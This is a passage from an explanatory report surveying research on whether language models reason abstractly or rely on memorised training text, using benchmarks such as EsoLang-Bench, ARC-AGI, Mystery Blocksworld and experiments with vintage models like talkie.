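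### Removing an example instead of the surface

A model that answers from memory should still be able to answer when some of the examples are missing. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, took 53 problems from the United Kingdom contest and deleted one example from each, where possible one containing a word found nowhere else. In a Pali problem, for instance, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. They told the models to answer "N/A" wherever the remaining information was not enough.

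The models seldom declined a puzzle because of a deletion. GPT-5.4 never did, and Gemini 3 Flash did twice. Gemini's average score on the puzzles it attempted fell from 74.7% to 70.4%. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion of an example that Gemini itself, acting as a judge, rated essential.

Recall of published answers could explain such cases, but Majmudar and Filatova don't claim that it does. A model can sometimes reconstruct a missing word from related forms in the other examples. Each score also covers a whole puzzle, and a deletion usually affects only a few of the questions. Each model had only one attempt at each version, so Gemini's Cherokee score could have risen because it did better on the unaffected questions. The clearest finding is that models guess instead of admitting that they can't know the answer.

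### Base nine and longer working

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues that predates these olympiad tests, changed the usual assumptions of 11 tasks. In one, models had to add numbers in base nine, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. In others, they had to work with a version of Python that counts list positions from one, or with a chessboard on which knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4 and the other models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the ordinary ones. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the new conventions.

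Base nine requires more care than base ten, so longer working may explain part of the drop in scores. But the models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, even though adding in base eight is no simpler than adding in base nine. This suggests that practice affects scores, and it is some of the best early evidence that models rely on familiar versions of a procedure.

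Some disguises add work to a problem. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports average drops of 41% to 49% when experimenters rewrote logic questions in equivalent but less direct forms. In one example, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 become Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, so a solver has to keep track of which planet stands for which number as well as solve the original problem. The drop shows that models struggle with the longer problem, but it can't show that they had memorised the shorter one. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, so reasoning did not remove the difficulty.

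### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

The same uncertainty about extra work led to a dispute over letter-string analogies. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*, because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the analogy problems they tried, including ones like this. They described analogical reasoning as an ability that had emerged from training on text.

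Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in 2024 with tests that used shuffled alphabets. Suppose an alphabet begins *q d m x b t w r*. If *q d m x* changes to *q d m b*, then *m x b t* should change to *m x b w*. The rule is still to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but the solver has to use the new order. People continued to do well on such problems, while the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that people have. *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (2024) describes the wider question as whether models reason abstractly or match "reasoning patterns memorized from their training data".

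Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled problems test counting as well as analogy. To find the letter after *t*, a model has to locate *t* in an unfamiliar list and move along the right number of places, and language models of that time were bad at counting positions. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did.

This reply makes a convincing case that GPT-4's earlier failures don't show it had missed the rule, because it could not have written a program that gave the right answers without identifying the relationship between the strings. However, Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a shuffled alphabet. So if counting explains the failures, the models must have been able to do one such step but not several in a row.

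GPT-4 also needed no code for the ordinary alphabet, whose order it had seen many times. Both sides can be right if GPT-4 had an abstract rule but needed a familiar alphabet to apply it reliably. If abstraction is defined as working use, GPT-4 passes the test with code but often fails without it.

### Planning with misleading names

Mystery Blocksworld, a set of planning puzzles by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, disguises a problem by changing its words rather than its letters. In the original, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks by picking them up and putting them down. In the disguised version, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". The rules for what each action requires and changes stay the same, so both versions are equally easy for a planning program that uses only those rules.

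Early chatbots' scores fell when the names in a puzzle were disguised. GPT-4 solved about a third of the original puzzles and almost none of the disguised ones. In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 98% of the originals and 53% of the disguised puzzles, but only 37% when the names were random strings. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a specialised planning program. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of GPT-5 and two other reasoning models, but by less than in earlier reports.

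Research on games supports the same conclusion. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the formal rules of 35 games and had them work out the state of a game after several moves. It then replaced the meaningful names in the rules with placeholders such as *term1*, unrelated dictionary words or random strings. Scores fell only mildly, which suggests that the models did not need to recognise the games.

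Dictionary words lowered scores the most and random strings the least. A word such as "attack" has a usual meaning that conflicts with its role in the rules, and the model has to ignore that meaning. People have similar trouble when they must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The order of difficulty is also evidence against bad tokenisation being the main cause of the drop in these models, because dictionary words usually have convenient tokens and random strings don't. For o1-preview, random strings had been harder than misleading words, so the effect of a particular disguise seems to depend on the model and the task.

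### When the test stops resembling the examples

Disguising a problem removes its resemblance to the training text. An experimenter can also remove the resemblance between the test and the examples in the prompt. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025; revised February 2026) did this with nine tasks and almost 1.9 million predictions from each of four models.

Most of the tasks have simple rules. In one, the model decides whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. In another, it decides whether *abcabb* occurs inside a longer string of letters. The tasks use artificial symbols, so a model can't draw on what it knows about ordinary words. De Wynter generated the examples in the prompt using one set of probabilities for which symbol follows which, and some of the tests using different probabilities. Someone who counts the zeros will do equally well on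 both kinds of test.

The paper takes its standard from learning theory. A learner has learned a task if, for small numbers *ε* and *δ*,

Pr[error on new cases ≤ *ε*] ≥ 1 − *δ*,

even when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. In words, the learner must almost always have a low error rate, whatever the mix of cases. This is stricter than the usual version of the theory, which tests a learner on the same kind of cases it learned from. It is a good standard for rule use, though many useful learners would fail it.

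Accuracy rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful in most prompts. It fell as the tests became less like the examples, especially when the prompt told the model to write out its steps or when a program had optimised the instructions. With enough examples, the models did about as well when de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, so they must have been relying mostly on the examples. Simple statistical methods, such as choosing the label of the most similar examples, beat the models' average in half the tasks.

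de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because models pick up statistical regularities of the prompt more readily than the relationships that define the task. For the models in the experiment, that is a fair description. They were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5, and de Wynter left out reasoning models because experimenters can't control their built-in working. Reasoning models made the largest gains on scrambled languages and renamed planning puzzles, so the result can't be extended to them without a new test.

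## What success and failure on other novel tasks show

A language with scrambled letters is still a human language, with kinds of grammar that linguists have described many times. Two other tests are further from ordinary text. EsoLang-Bench has models write programs in languages that almost nobody uses, and ARC-AGI has them work out the rules of visual puzzles and games. Models did very badly on both at first and very well later, in one case without any change of model. These results are hard to interpret because a low score may mean that a task is unfamiliar or only that it is difficult, and a high score may come from abstraction or from practice on similar tasks.

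### Eighty problems in five odd languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, used five esoteric programming languages, which people design as jokes or experiments and not for practical work. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. A Befunge-98 program runs in several directions across a grid, a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. This Brainfuck program reads two digits and prints their sum:

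```
,>,<[->+<]
++++++[->--------<]>.
```

The program's memory is a row of cells, each containing a number, and a pointer marks one of them. The arrows move the pointer, the plus and minus signs change the marked number by one, the comma reads a character and the full stop prints one. Commands in square brackets repeat until the marked cell reaches zero.

Suppose the user types 2 and 3. Computers store these characters as 50 and 51, because the code for each digit is 48 more than its value. The first line reads them into neighbouring cells, then moves the first cell's value into the second, one unit at a time, which makes 101. The second line subtracts 48, as six lots of eight, and prints the character with code 53, which is 5.

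The program works only if the sum is below ten. For 7 and 5 it prints `<`, which is character number 60. To print 12, it would have to separate the tens from the ones, and the language has no division. Brainfuck also has no names for anything, so the programmer has to remember what each cell contains and where the pointer is, and one missing arrow makes every later command act on the wrong cell. A good Python programmer with a complete manual would make such mistakes too.

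Sharma and Chopra gave the models 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, along with each language's documentation. A problem counted as solved if the model's program passed six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The best result in an esoteric language was 9 of 80 (11%), which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could see its errors and try up to five times. No model solved any problems in Whitespace.

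Different versions of *EsoLang-Bench* report different figures. The project page puts frontier models at about 90% in Python and 3.8% in esoteric languages. The 3.8% is probably one model's average over all five esoteric languages, whereas 11% is the best score in a single language. In the current version of the paper, the best five-language average is 17 of 400, or 4.3%. A workshop abstract compares scores of 0 to 11% in the esoteric languages with 85 to 95% on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard coding tests with different problems. The current paper's comparison is fairer because it uses the same 80 problems throughout.

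Adding three solved programs to the prompt made no reliable difference. Sharma and Chopra report a gain of 0.8 percentage points, but their detailed results add up to 26 solved problems in 2,000 attempts without examples and 31 in 2,000 with them, a gain of 0.25 points. According to the workshop abstract, in-context learning "primarily activates training priors", which is close to the sceptics' view.

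Scores this close to zero can't support that conclusion. Even a person who was very good at abstraction would not learn to do long division in Brainfuck from three easy programs. Examples did help in Pyth, a terse language related to Python and one of four in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*. Sharma and Chopra report that accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.7% to 30.8% and attribute this to its resemblance to Python, though Pyth may also just be easier to write.

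### Rare or difficult?

Sharma and Chopra measured each language's rarity by counting the GitHub projects tagged with its name. Python has about 685,000, Brainfuck 2,028, Whitespace 125, Befunge-98 86, Unlambda 25 and Shakespeare 11. They acknowledge that the rare languages are also difficult by design, but still explain the drop from 100% to 11% by the languages' rarity in training text.

The scores don't follow the project counts. GPT-5.4 did best in Befunge-98, which is rarer than Whitespace, and did worse in Brainfuck, which has more than twenty times as many projects as Befunge-98. So the languages themselves must matter as well. The mistakes also suggest this, because GPT-5.4 seemed to have learned what the commands did but could not keep track of them. Most of its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs had valid syntax but crashed or printed the wrong output, often because the model had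 lost count of its cells or sent the program in the wrong direction.

The design of the test makes rarity and difficulty impossible to separate.

| | Easy to write | Hard to write |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of training text | Python, JavaScript | None tested |
| Little training text | None tested | Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda, Shakespeare |

A drop from the top left of the table to the bottom right could come from either cause or both. A new language about as easy to write as Python would fill one of the gaps.

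### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The same problems gave a very different result three months later. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents, which are models with software that lets them edit files and run programs. The agents worked through the 80 problems in order. They could run their programs any number of times, reuse code from earlier problems, and try each problem's hidden tests up to three times. The researchers dropped Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

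GPT-5.4 took part in both experiments.

| Problems GPT-5.4 solved, out of 80 | Best result in the first test | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 5 | 79 |
| Befunge-98 | 9 | 80 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 80 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 80 |

Whitespace was no more common in June than in March, so the earlier scores of zero did not show that the model was incapable of using its rules. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, solved 65 of the Whitespace problems when run as an agent.

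In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. Nothing in the prompt had suggested this technique, which is called metaprogramming. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed every test. Python let it name each memory cell and reuse one routine for printing numbers.

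When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 scored far above the 5 it got in the first test. Running and correcting its programs apparently helped a great deal.

### Does the workaround count?

A sceptic can say that these agents avoided the test, because they turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one and did most of the work in a language they had trained on extensively. The score of 29 is the relevant measure of whether a model can write fluently in a strange notation.

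However, writing a Brainfuck generator requires more than knowing Python. The generator has to encode Brainfuck's rules correctly, and one wrong assumption about the pointer would ruin thousands of characters of output. It also has to produce programs that were in neither the training text nor the prompt. Such a generator meets the definition of abstraction used here, as did the program ChatGPT wrote to translate Glorp. A human programmer who needed 24,500 characters of Brainfuck would also be wise to write a generator.

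The agents may not have invented the methods, though. Some of the 2,028 Brainfuck projects on GitHub may be generators of this kind, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were new to the models. The experiment is better evidence that agents can apply unusual rules accurately than that the rules were new to them.

The researchers also tried to teach the strategy to weaker agents. They gave these agents written advice based on the strong agents' work, either alone or with a small library of helper code. The library included routines for arithmetic and for assigning cells but no solved problems.

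| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet could combine reliable pieces into programs for new problems but could not build those pieces from a description. Asking only whether Sonnet "can abstract" would miss this difference. Its score of 12 without the helper code made it look almost as weak as Haiku, but it could do much more when it had the code.

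Ordinary coding tests don't reveal such differences either. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix problems in real Python projects, all six agents scored between 73% and 80%. Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5.4, but on the esoteric languages it averaged 11%, while GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%. Models with similar scores on familiar tasks may therefore perform very differently on unfamiliar ones.

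### Chollet's definition and a puzzle about loops

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can obtain almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. If two programs start with the same knowledge, and one learns to play chess well after a hundred games while the other needs a million to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

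To measure this, Chollet published a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines cross a black background. In each "after" grid, the black areas enclosed by green have turned yellow, while areas with a gap in their border are still black. A solver needs the idea of inside and outside, but no language or facts about the world.

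The pairs of grids serve the same purpose as the example sentences in the toy language. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to an earlier puzzle doesn't help.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder, for example by combining several of them or making one depend on context. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal by taking actions and seeing what changes. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, describes this change in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* as a move from passive puzzles to interactive ones. It also compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need.

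### From 0.5% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to R&D World. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By the end of November, several models had near-perfect scores on all three tests. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the scores for the standard set-up in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

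| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, maker's set-up | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The two set-ups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the record of long games to save space. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that settings of this kind tripled GPT-5.6's score. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. As with Whitespace, part of the early failure came from the test conditions rather than the novelty of the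 rules.

The most detailed cost figures are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best standard run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while its best run with full memory scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. Each cost covers a whole set of games. People received about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus a bonus for finishing one.

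Much cheaper systems have also improved on the grid puzzles. Entries to the 2025 contest had to run on limited hardware, and the winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about 20 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles without an internet connection, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports.

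In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate trial that allowed it to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Other agents use the same method. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers mostly report their own scores, an agent that writes each game's rules as a Python program and uses it to plan scored 99% on the public games, at a cost of $400.

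These programs resemble the Brainfuck generators, except that nobody gave the agent the rules. A program that correctly predicts positions the player has never reached is good evidence of a working rule, because a list of remembered moves would not contain those positions.

### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize keeps the puzzles for its main scores unpublished, which makes it hard for models to memorise the answers. But developers can study the public puzzles and generate any number of similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, says that NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, relied heavily on such synthetic data. The report also warns that models' scores depend on how well their training covers the knowledge the puzzles require. It calls this a new form of contamination, which is correlated training text in the terms used here.

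The organisers, ARC Prize (2025), had reported a sign of this. Models receive the grids as numbers, with a different digit for each colour. One model used the correct colour names in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned colours. It had presumably learned the code from ARC material in its training text. This shows that the format was no longer new to the model, though not that it had seen the hidden puzzles. A headline in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) makes the harsher claim that developers had simply optimised for the test.

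Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a very small network that can't read text but solved 44% of the public test puzzles after training only on ARC puzzles. It trained for an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using about 1,000 puzzles, including the example pairs of the test puzzles but not their answers. Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles.

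A sceptic can say this result shows that practice on one type of puzzle is enough to score 44%. But each test puzzle still combined the concepts in its own way, and a thousand puzzles is very little experience by Chollet's standard. The same network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that its practice did not carry over well to more complicated rules.

Human scores also need careful interpretation. When ARC Prize says people can solve every game, it means at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles. The study assigned ten workers to each puzzle, and at least one of the ten solved it in 99% of cases. The best models now probably do much better than the average person on the grid puzzles.

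They also learn quickly within a game. With full memory, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is the nearest ARC Prize has come to measuring what Chollet defined, but it counts only the experience a player gains during the game, while Chollet's definition also counts what the player brings to it. A person has years of experience playing games, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on a great many small puzzle games or none. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence, and pointed out that the games are small and predictable compared with the real world.

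Even if researchers keep test puzzles secret, they can't tell how much practice a model has had unless they know what was in its training text. For example, a model trained only on text written before 1931 can't have encountered a computer program before someone shows it Python.

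## What models do when their training text is known

Researchers who control a model's training text can test whether an ability comes from related text by leaving that text out. If the model still has the ability, the missing text can't be the explanation. Inventing a stranger language doesn't settle the question, because a sceptic can still name a real language that resembles it.

Researchers have controlled the training text by leaving out everything written after a certain date, deleting one construction from ordinary English, or generating all the text with a program. Most of their models are small, because retraining a large one for every deletion costs too much, so it is often unclear whether the results hold for the models people use.

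### A model from 1930

A vintage model learns only from text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents one with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The researchers also trained a twin on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text. The twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, according to talkie-lm, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

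Python dates from 1991, so talkie's training text should have contained no Python programs. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, to test whether vintage models could learn the language from a prompt. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the code. The prompt also contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The researchers tested several pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on the web.

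Each model had 100 attempts at a problem, and one correct program was enough. This is a generous rule. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰,

which is 63% when *p* is only 1%. Even so, the scale of the published chart runs only to 25%, or about 41 problems. The vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones, but improved slowly and steadily as the amount of training computation grew.

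### One changed character

The most interesting success was a problem called `decode_shift`. The prompt contains a function that encodes a word by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model has to write the function that decodes it. The heart of the encoding function is this expression:

```
((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")
```

Here `ch` is a letter, `ord` gives its code number (97 for *a*), and `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, so the alphabet starts again after *z*. Talkie copied the whole function and changed the first plus sign to a minus. The table shows the steps when *x* goes through the encoding function and the result, *c*, goes through talkie's version.

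| Step | Encoding *x* | Decoding *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Find the letter's code number | 120 | 99 |
| Add 5, or subtract 5 in talkie's version | 125 | 94 |
| Subtract 97, the code number of *a* | 28 | −3 |
| Take the remainder after division by 26 | 2 | 23 |
| Add 97 again | 99 | 120 |
| Turn the number back into a letter | *c* | *x* |

The expression has two plus signs, and changing the second one would have made the program crash. Luck also helped, because in Python the remainder of −3 divided by 26 is 23, the correct value for the decoder. In C it is −3, and the same edit would have turned *c* into a caret (^).

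Levine and colleagues write that this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions", and it is some evidence of that. The line has 77 characters, which allow about 7,000 one-character replacements, and only a handful produce a working decoder. A hundred random changes would usually miss them all. But talkie's changes were not random. Plus and minus occur in the same places in arithmetic, old books contain a lot of arithmetic, and other functions in the prompt may have contained subtractions.

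The solution is also a small edit of stored text, which comes close to the definition of memorisation used here, although the one new character is the part that matters. A better problem would make the simple edit fail. Suppose the encoder doubles a number and then adds 5, so that 4 becomes 13. A decoder has to subtract 5 and then halve the result. A model that replaced each operation with its opposite but kept the original order would halve 13, subtract 5 and get 1.5.

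Levine and colleagues report that every correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small modification of an example in the prompt. They say there is "a long way to go before this capability is notable". The results show that a model can use a few pieces of an entirely unfamiliar notation, but not that it can learn to program from a prompt.

### Weak models and dirty text

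Talkie's failures are harder to interpret than its successes because it is a weak model by current standards. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared it with other models on standard tests. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, talkie scored 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many weights, scored 48.8%, and a small 2025 Qwen3 model scored 65.9%. A model of talkie's strength would probably struggle with longer programs whatever its training text contained, and the twin's low HumanEval scores support this.

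The old text is also full of errors, because the software that converted scanned pages into text often garbled them. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin therefore had two advantages in the programming test, since its training text contained programs and was cleaner. A twin trained on modern web text with all the programs removed would show how much of the difference came from the programs.

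A cutoff date is also hard to enforce. The report by Levine and colleagues shows that some later text got into their vintage models, though they call such models "contamination-free by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The version with 13 billion picked up facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such leaks can come from scans with wrong dates, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Luo and colleagues mention another vintage model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

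One way to look for leaks is to measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events. The measure is

bits per byte = −log₂ *P*(description) / length in bytes,

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the description. Luo and colleagues applied it to 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Vintage models found events after their cutoffs more surprising, while the results for Llama 3.1, an ordinary modern model, stayed comparatively flat. The measure shows that most later history is missing, but it can't show that no page of code slipped in. For the programming test, a search of the corpus for code would be more useful. Still, knowing about Roosevelt doesn't help anyone write Python, so the known leaks do little damage to that result.

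The chat version of talkie is less suitable for such tests than the base model because Levine and colleagues trained it partly on ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, both modern models. Luo and colleagues were stricter with their model, which has a 1913 cutoff. They took its training answers from old documents and rejected any answer with a word missing from its source, apart from a short list of function words.

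### Teaching talkie to repair software

*talkie-1930-coder* describes how a developer who uses the name ricdomolm trained talkie further on 100,000 records of coding agents at work, then tested it on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairs to real Python projects. The retrained talkie solved an average of 20 problems, or 4.48%. The web-trained twin solved 5.75% after the same extra training, according to ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*. Talkie solved 16 to 23 problems in each of its five runs and the twin solved 23 to 31 in each of its three, so the results overlap and the true difference could be very small.

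The 1930 model's success doesn't show that it can learn from a prompt, because the extra training changed its weights. It does show that a model first trained on old books can become a weak programmer almost as easily as one first trained on the web. Testing whether the old books helped at all would require training a third model on the same 100,000 records, starting from random weights.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a much stronger vintage model, at about the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. Talkie-lm's collection lists only models with 13 billion weights, and *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark published in September that tests how well models represent the past, also used the 13-billion version. Other vintage models have cutoffs from 1875 to 1946, but published tests of them mostly cover history and general language ability. The programming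 test is still the best experiment on whether a vintage model can learn something new from a prompt.

### Deleting one construction

A cutoff date removes so much text that it is hard to say which missing part made the difference. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed much less in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024). They studied rare phrases such as "a beautiful five days". English normally doesn't allow *a* before a plural noun, so "a five days" is wrong, but adding an adjective makes the phrase acceptable.

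Misra and Mahowald trained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up. They then trained others from scratch on the same corpus after deleting the sentences with constructions like "a beautiful five days". To test the models, they compared the probability of a correct phrase with the probabilities of altered versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

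The models that had never seen the construction did worse than those that had, but they still preferred the correct phrases more often than they would by chance. To find the source of this knowledge, Misra and Mahowald also deleted sentences with related patterns from the training text. Some had *a* before a plural noun, as in "a few days", and others treated a plural amount as a single thing, as in "five days is a long time". Without such sentences, the models learned the missing construction less well.

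Both sides can use this result. Sceptics are right that related text explains much of the success, and here the researchers could identify the related text and measure its effect. But the models had to extend what they learned from "a few days" to a construction absent from their training text, which meets the definition of abstraction.

The deletions probably weren't perfect, since an automatic search can miss unusual sentences. The models also only had to judge phrases, which is easier than producing them. Nobody can repeat the experiment on GPT-5 without retraining it. But a large model has much more related text to draw on, so it would probably do at least as well.

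### Verbs that the model has never met

Tosolini and Blevins (2025), in *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages*, used a program to generate all the sentences in their invented languages. The languages had between 1 and 64 classes of verb. In Spanish, for example, "she speaks" is *habla* but "she eats" is *come*, because the two verbs belong to classes with different endings. In the invented languages, every verb was regular, and no two classes shared an ending.

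Researchers trained 800 copies of the smallest GPT-2 model on between 100 and a million sentences. Half started with random weights and half with the weights GPT-2 had learned from English text. Each test item was a pair of sentences that differed only in the ending of the verb, and a model was right if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

After training on a million sentences, all the models scored at least 97.5% at choosing the ending that matched the subject, as long as the verb had occurred in training. They did much worse with new verbs, especially in languages with many classes. Models trained on English first had no advantage, and with little training data they learned more slowly than models trained from scratch.

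In a second test, the models had to choose between endings from different verb classes. Nothing about a new verb shows which class it belongs to, so a score of 50% on new verbs is unavoidable. The researchers therefore also gave the models one correct sentence with the new verb before testing them on it, which is enough to identify the class because the classes share no endings. Models that started with random weights still scored no better than chance.

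With small amounts of training data, the models that started with English reached about 68%. Tosolini and Blevins attribute this to copying, because the example and the test needed the same verb form about one time in six. But a model that copied in those cases and guessed in the others would score only 58%, so either the matches were more common or the models did slightly more than copy.

Tosolini and Blevins conclude that the models mostly memorised which ending goes with which verb. That is a fair conclusion about these models, and a useful warning that near-perfect scores on familiar words can hide a failure to generalise. It has less bearing on in-context learning in large models. The program generated each training sentence independently, so training a model from random weights created no pressure to use one sentence to predict the next. Ordinary text creates that pressure constantly,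 because a name or technical term that occurs once in a document is likely to occur again.

### A hundred thousand small languages

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave a network this kind of practice in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Their invented languages are instructions for putting coloured circles in a row. The one that they used to compare the network with people includes these words:

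| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *dax*, *wif*, *lug*, *zup* | Red, green, blue, yellow | *dax*: red |
| *fep* | Repeat the item before it three times | *lug fep*: blue, blue, blue |
| *kiki* | Swap the items on either side | *dax kiki lug*: blue, red |
| *blicket* | Put the first item on both sides of the second | *wif blicket dax*: green, red, green |

The learner saw 14 examples, without definitions of the words, and then had to carry out new instructions. *Zup* appeared in the examples only by itself, so *zup fep* was a held-out combination, a pairing of known parts that the learner had never seen together. The right answer was three yellow circles.

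The network practised on about 100,000 other languages of this type, and word meanings changed from one language to the next. *Dax* might be a colour in one language and an instruction to repeat something in another. Storing a meaning for *dax* in the weights would have been useless, so the network had to work out each word's meaning from the examples every time. It gave the right answer 82.4% of the time on the test language, compared with an average of 80.7% for the 25 people in the study.

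The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one circle for each word. The similarity is less impressive than the score, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into its training answers.

This network had a standard design and learned from practice to combine known parts systematically, which counters an old claim that neural networks can't do this unless somebody builds rules into them. But it could only handle problems close to those it had practised. On SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the same method almost eliminated errors on new combinations of words but failed when the answers had to be longer than those in training.

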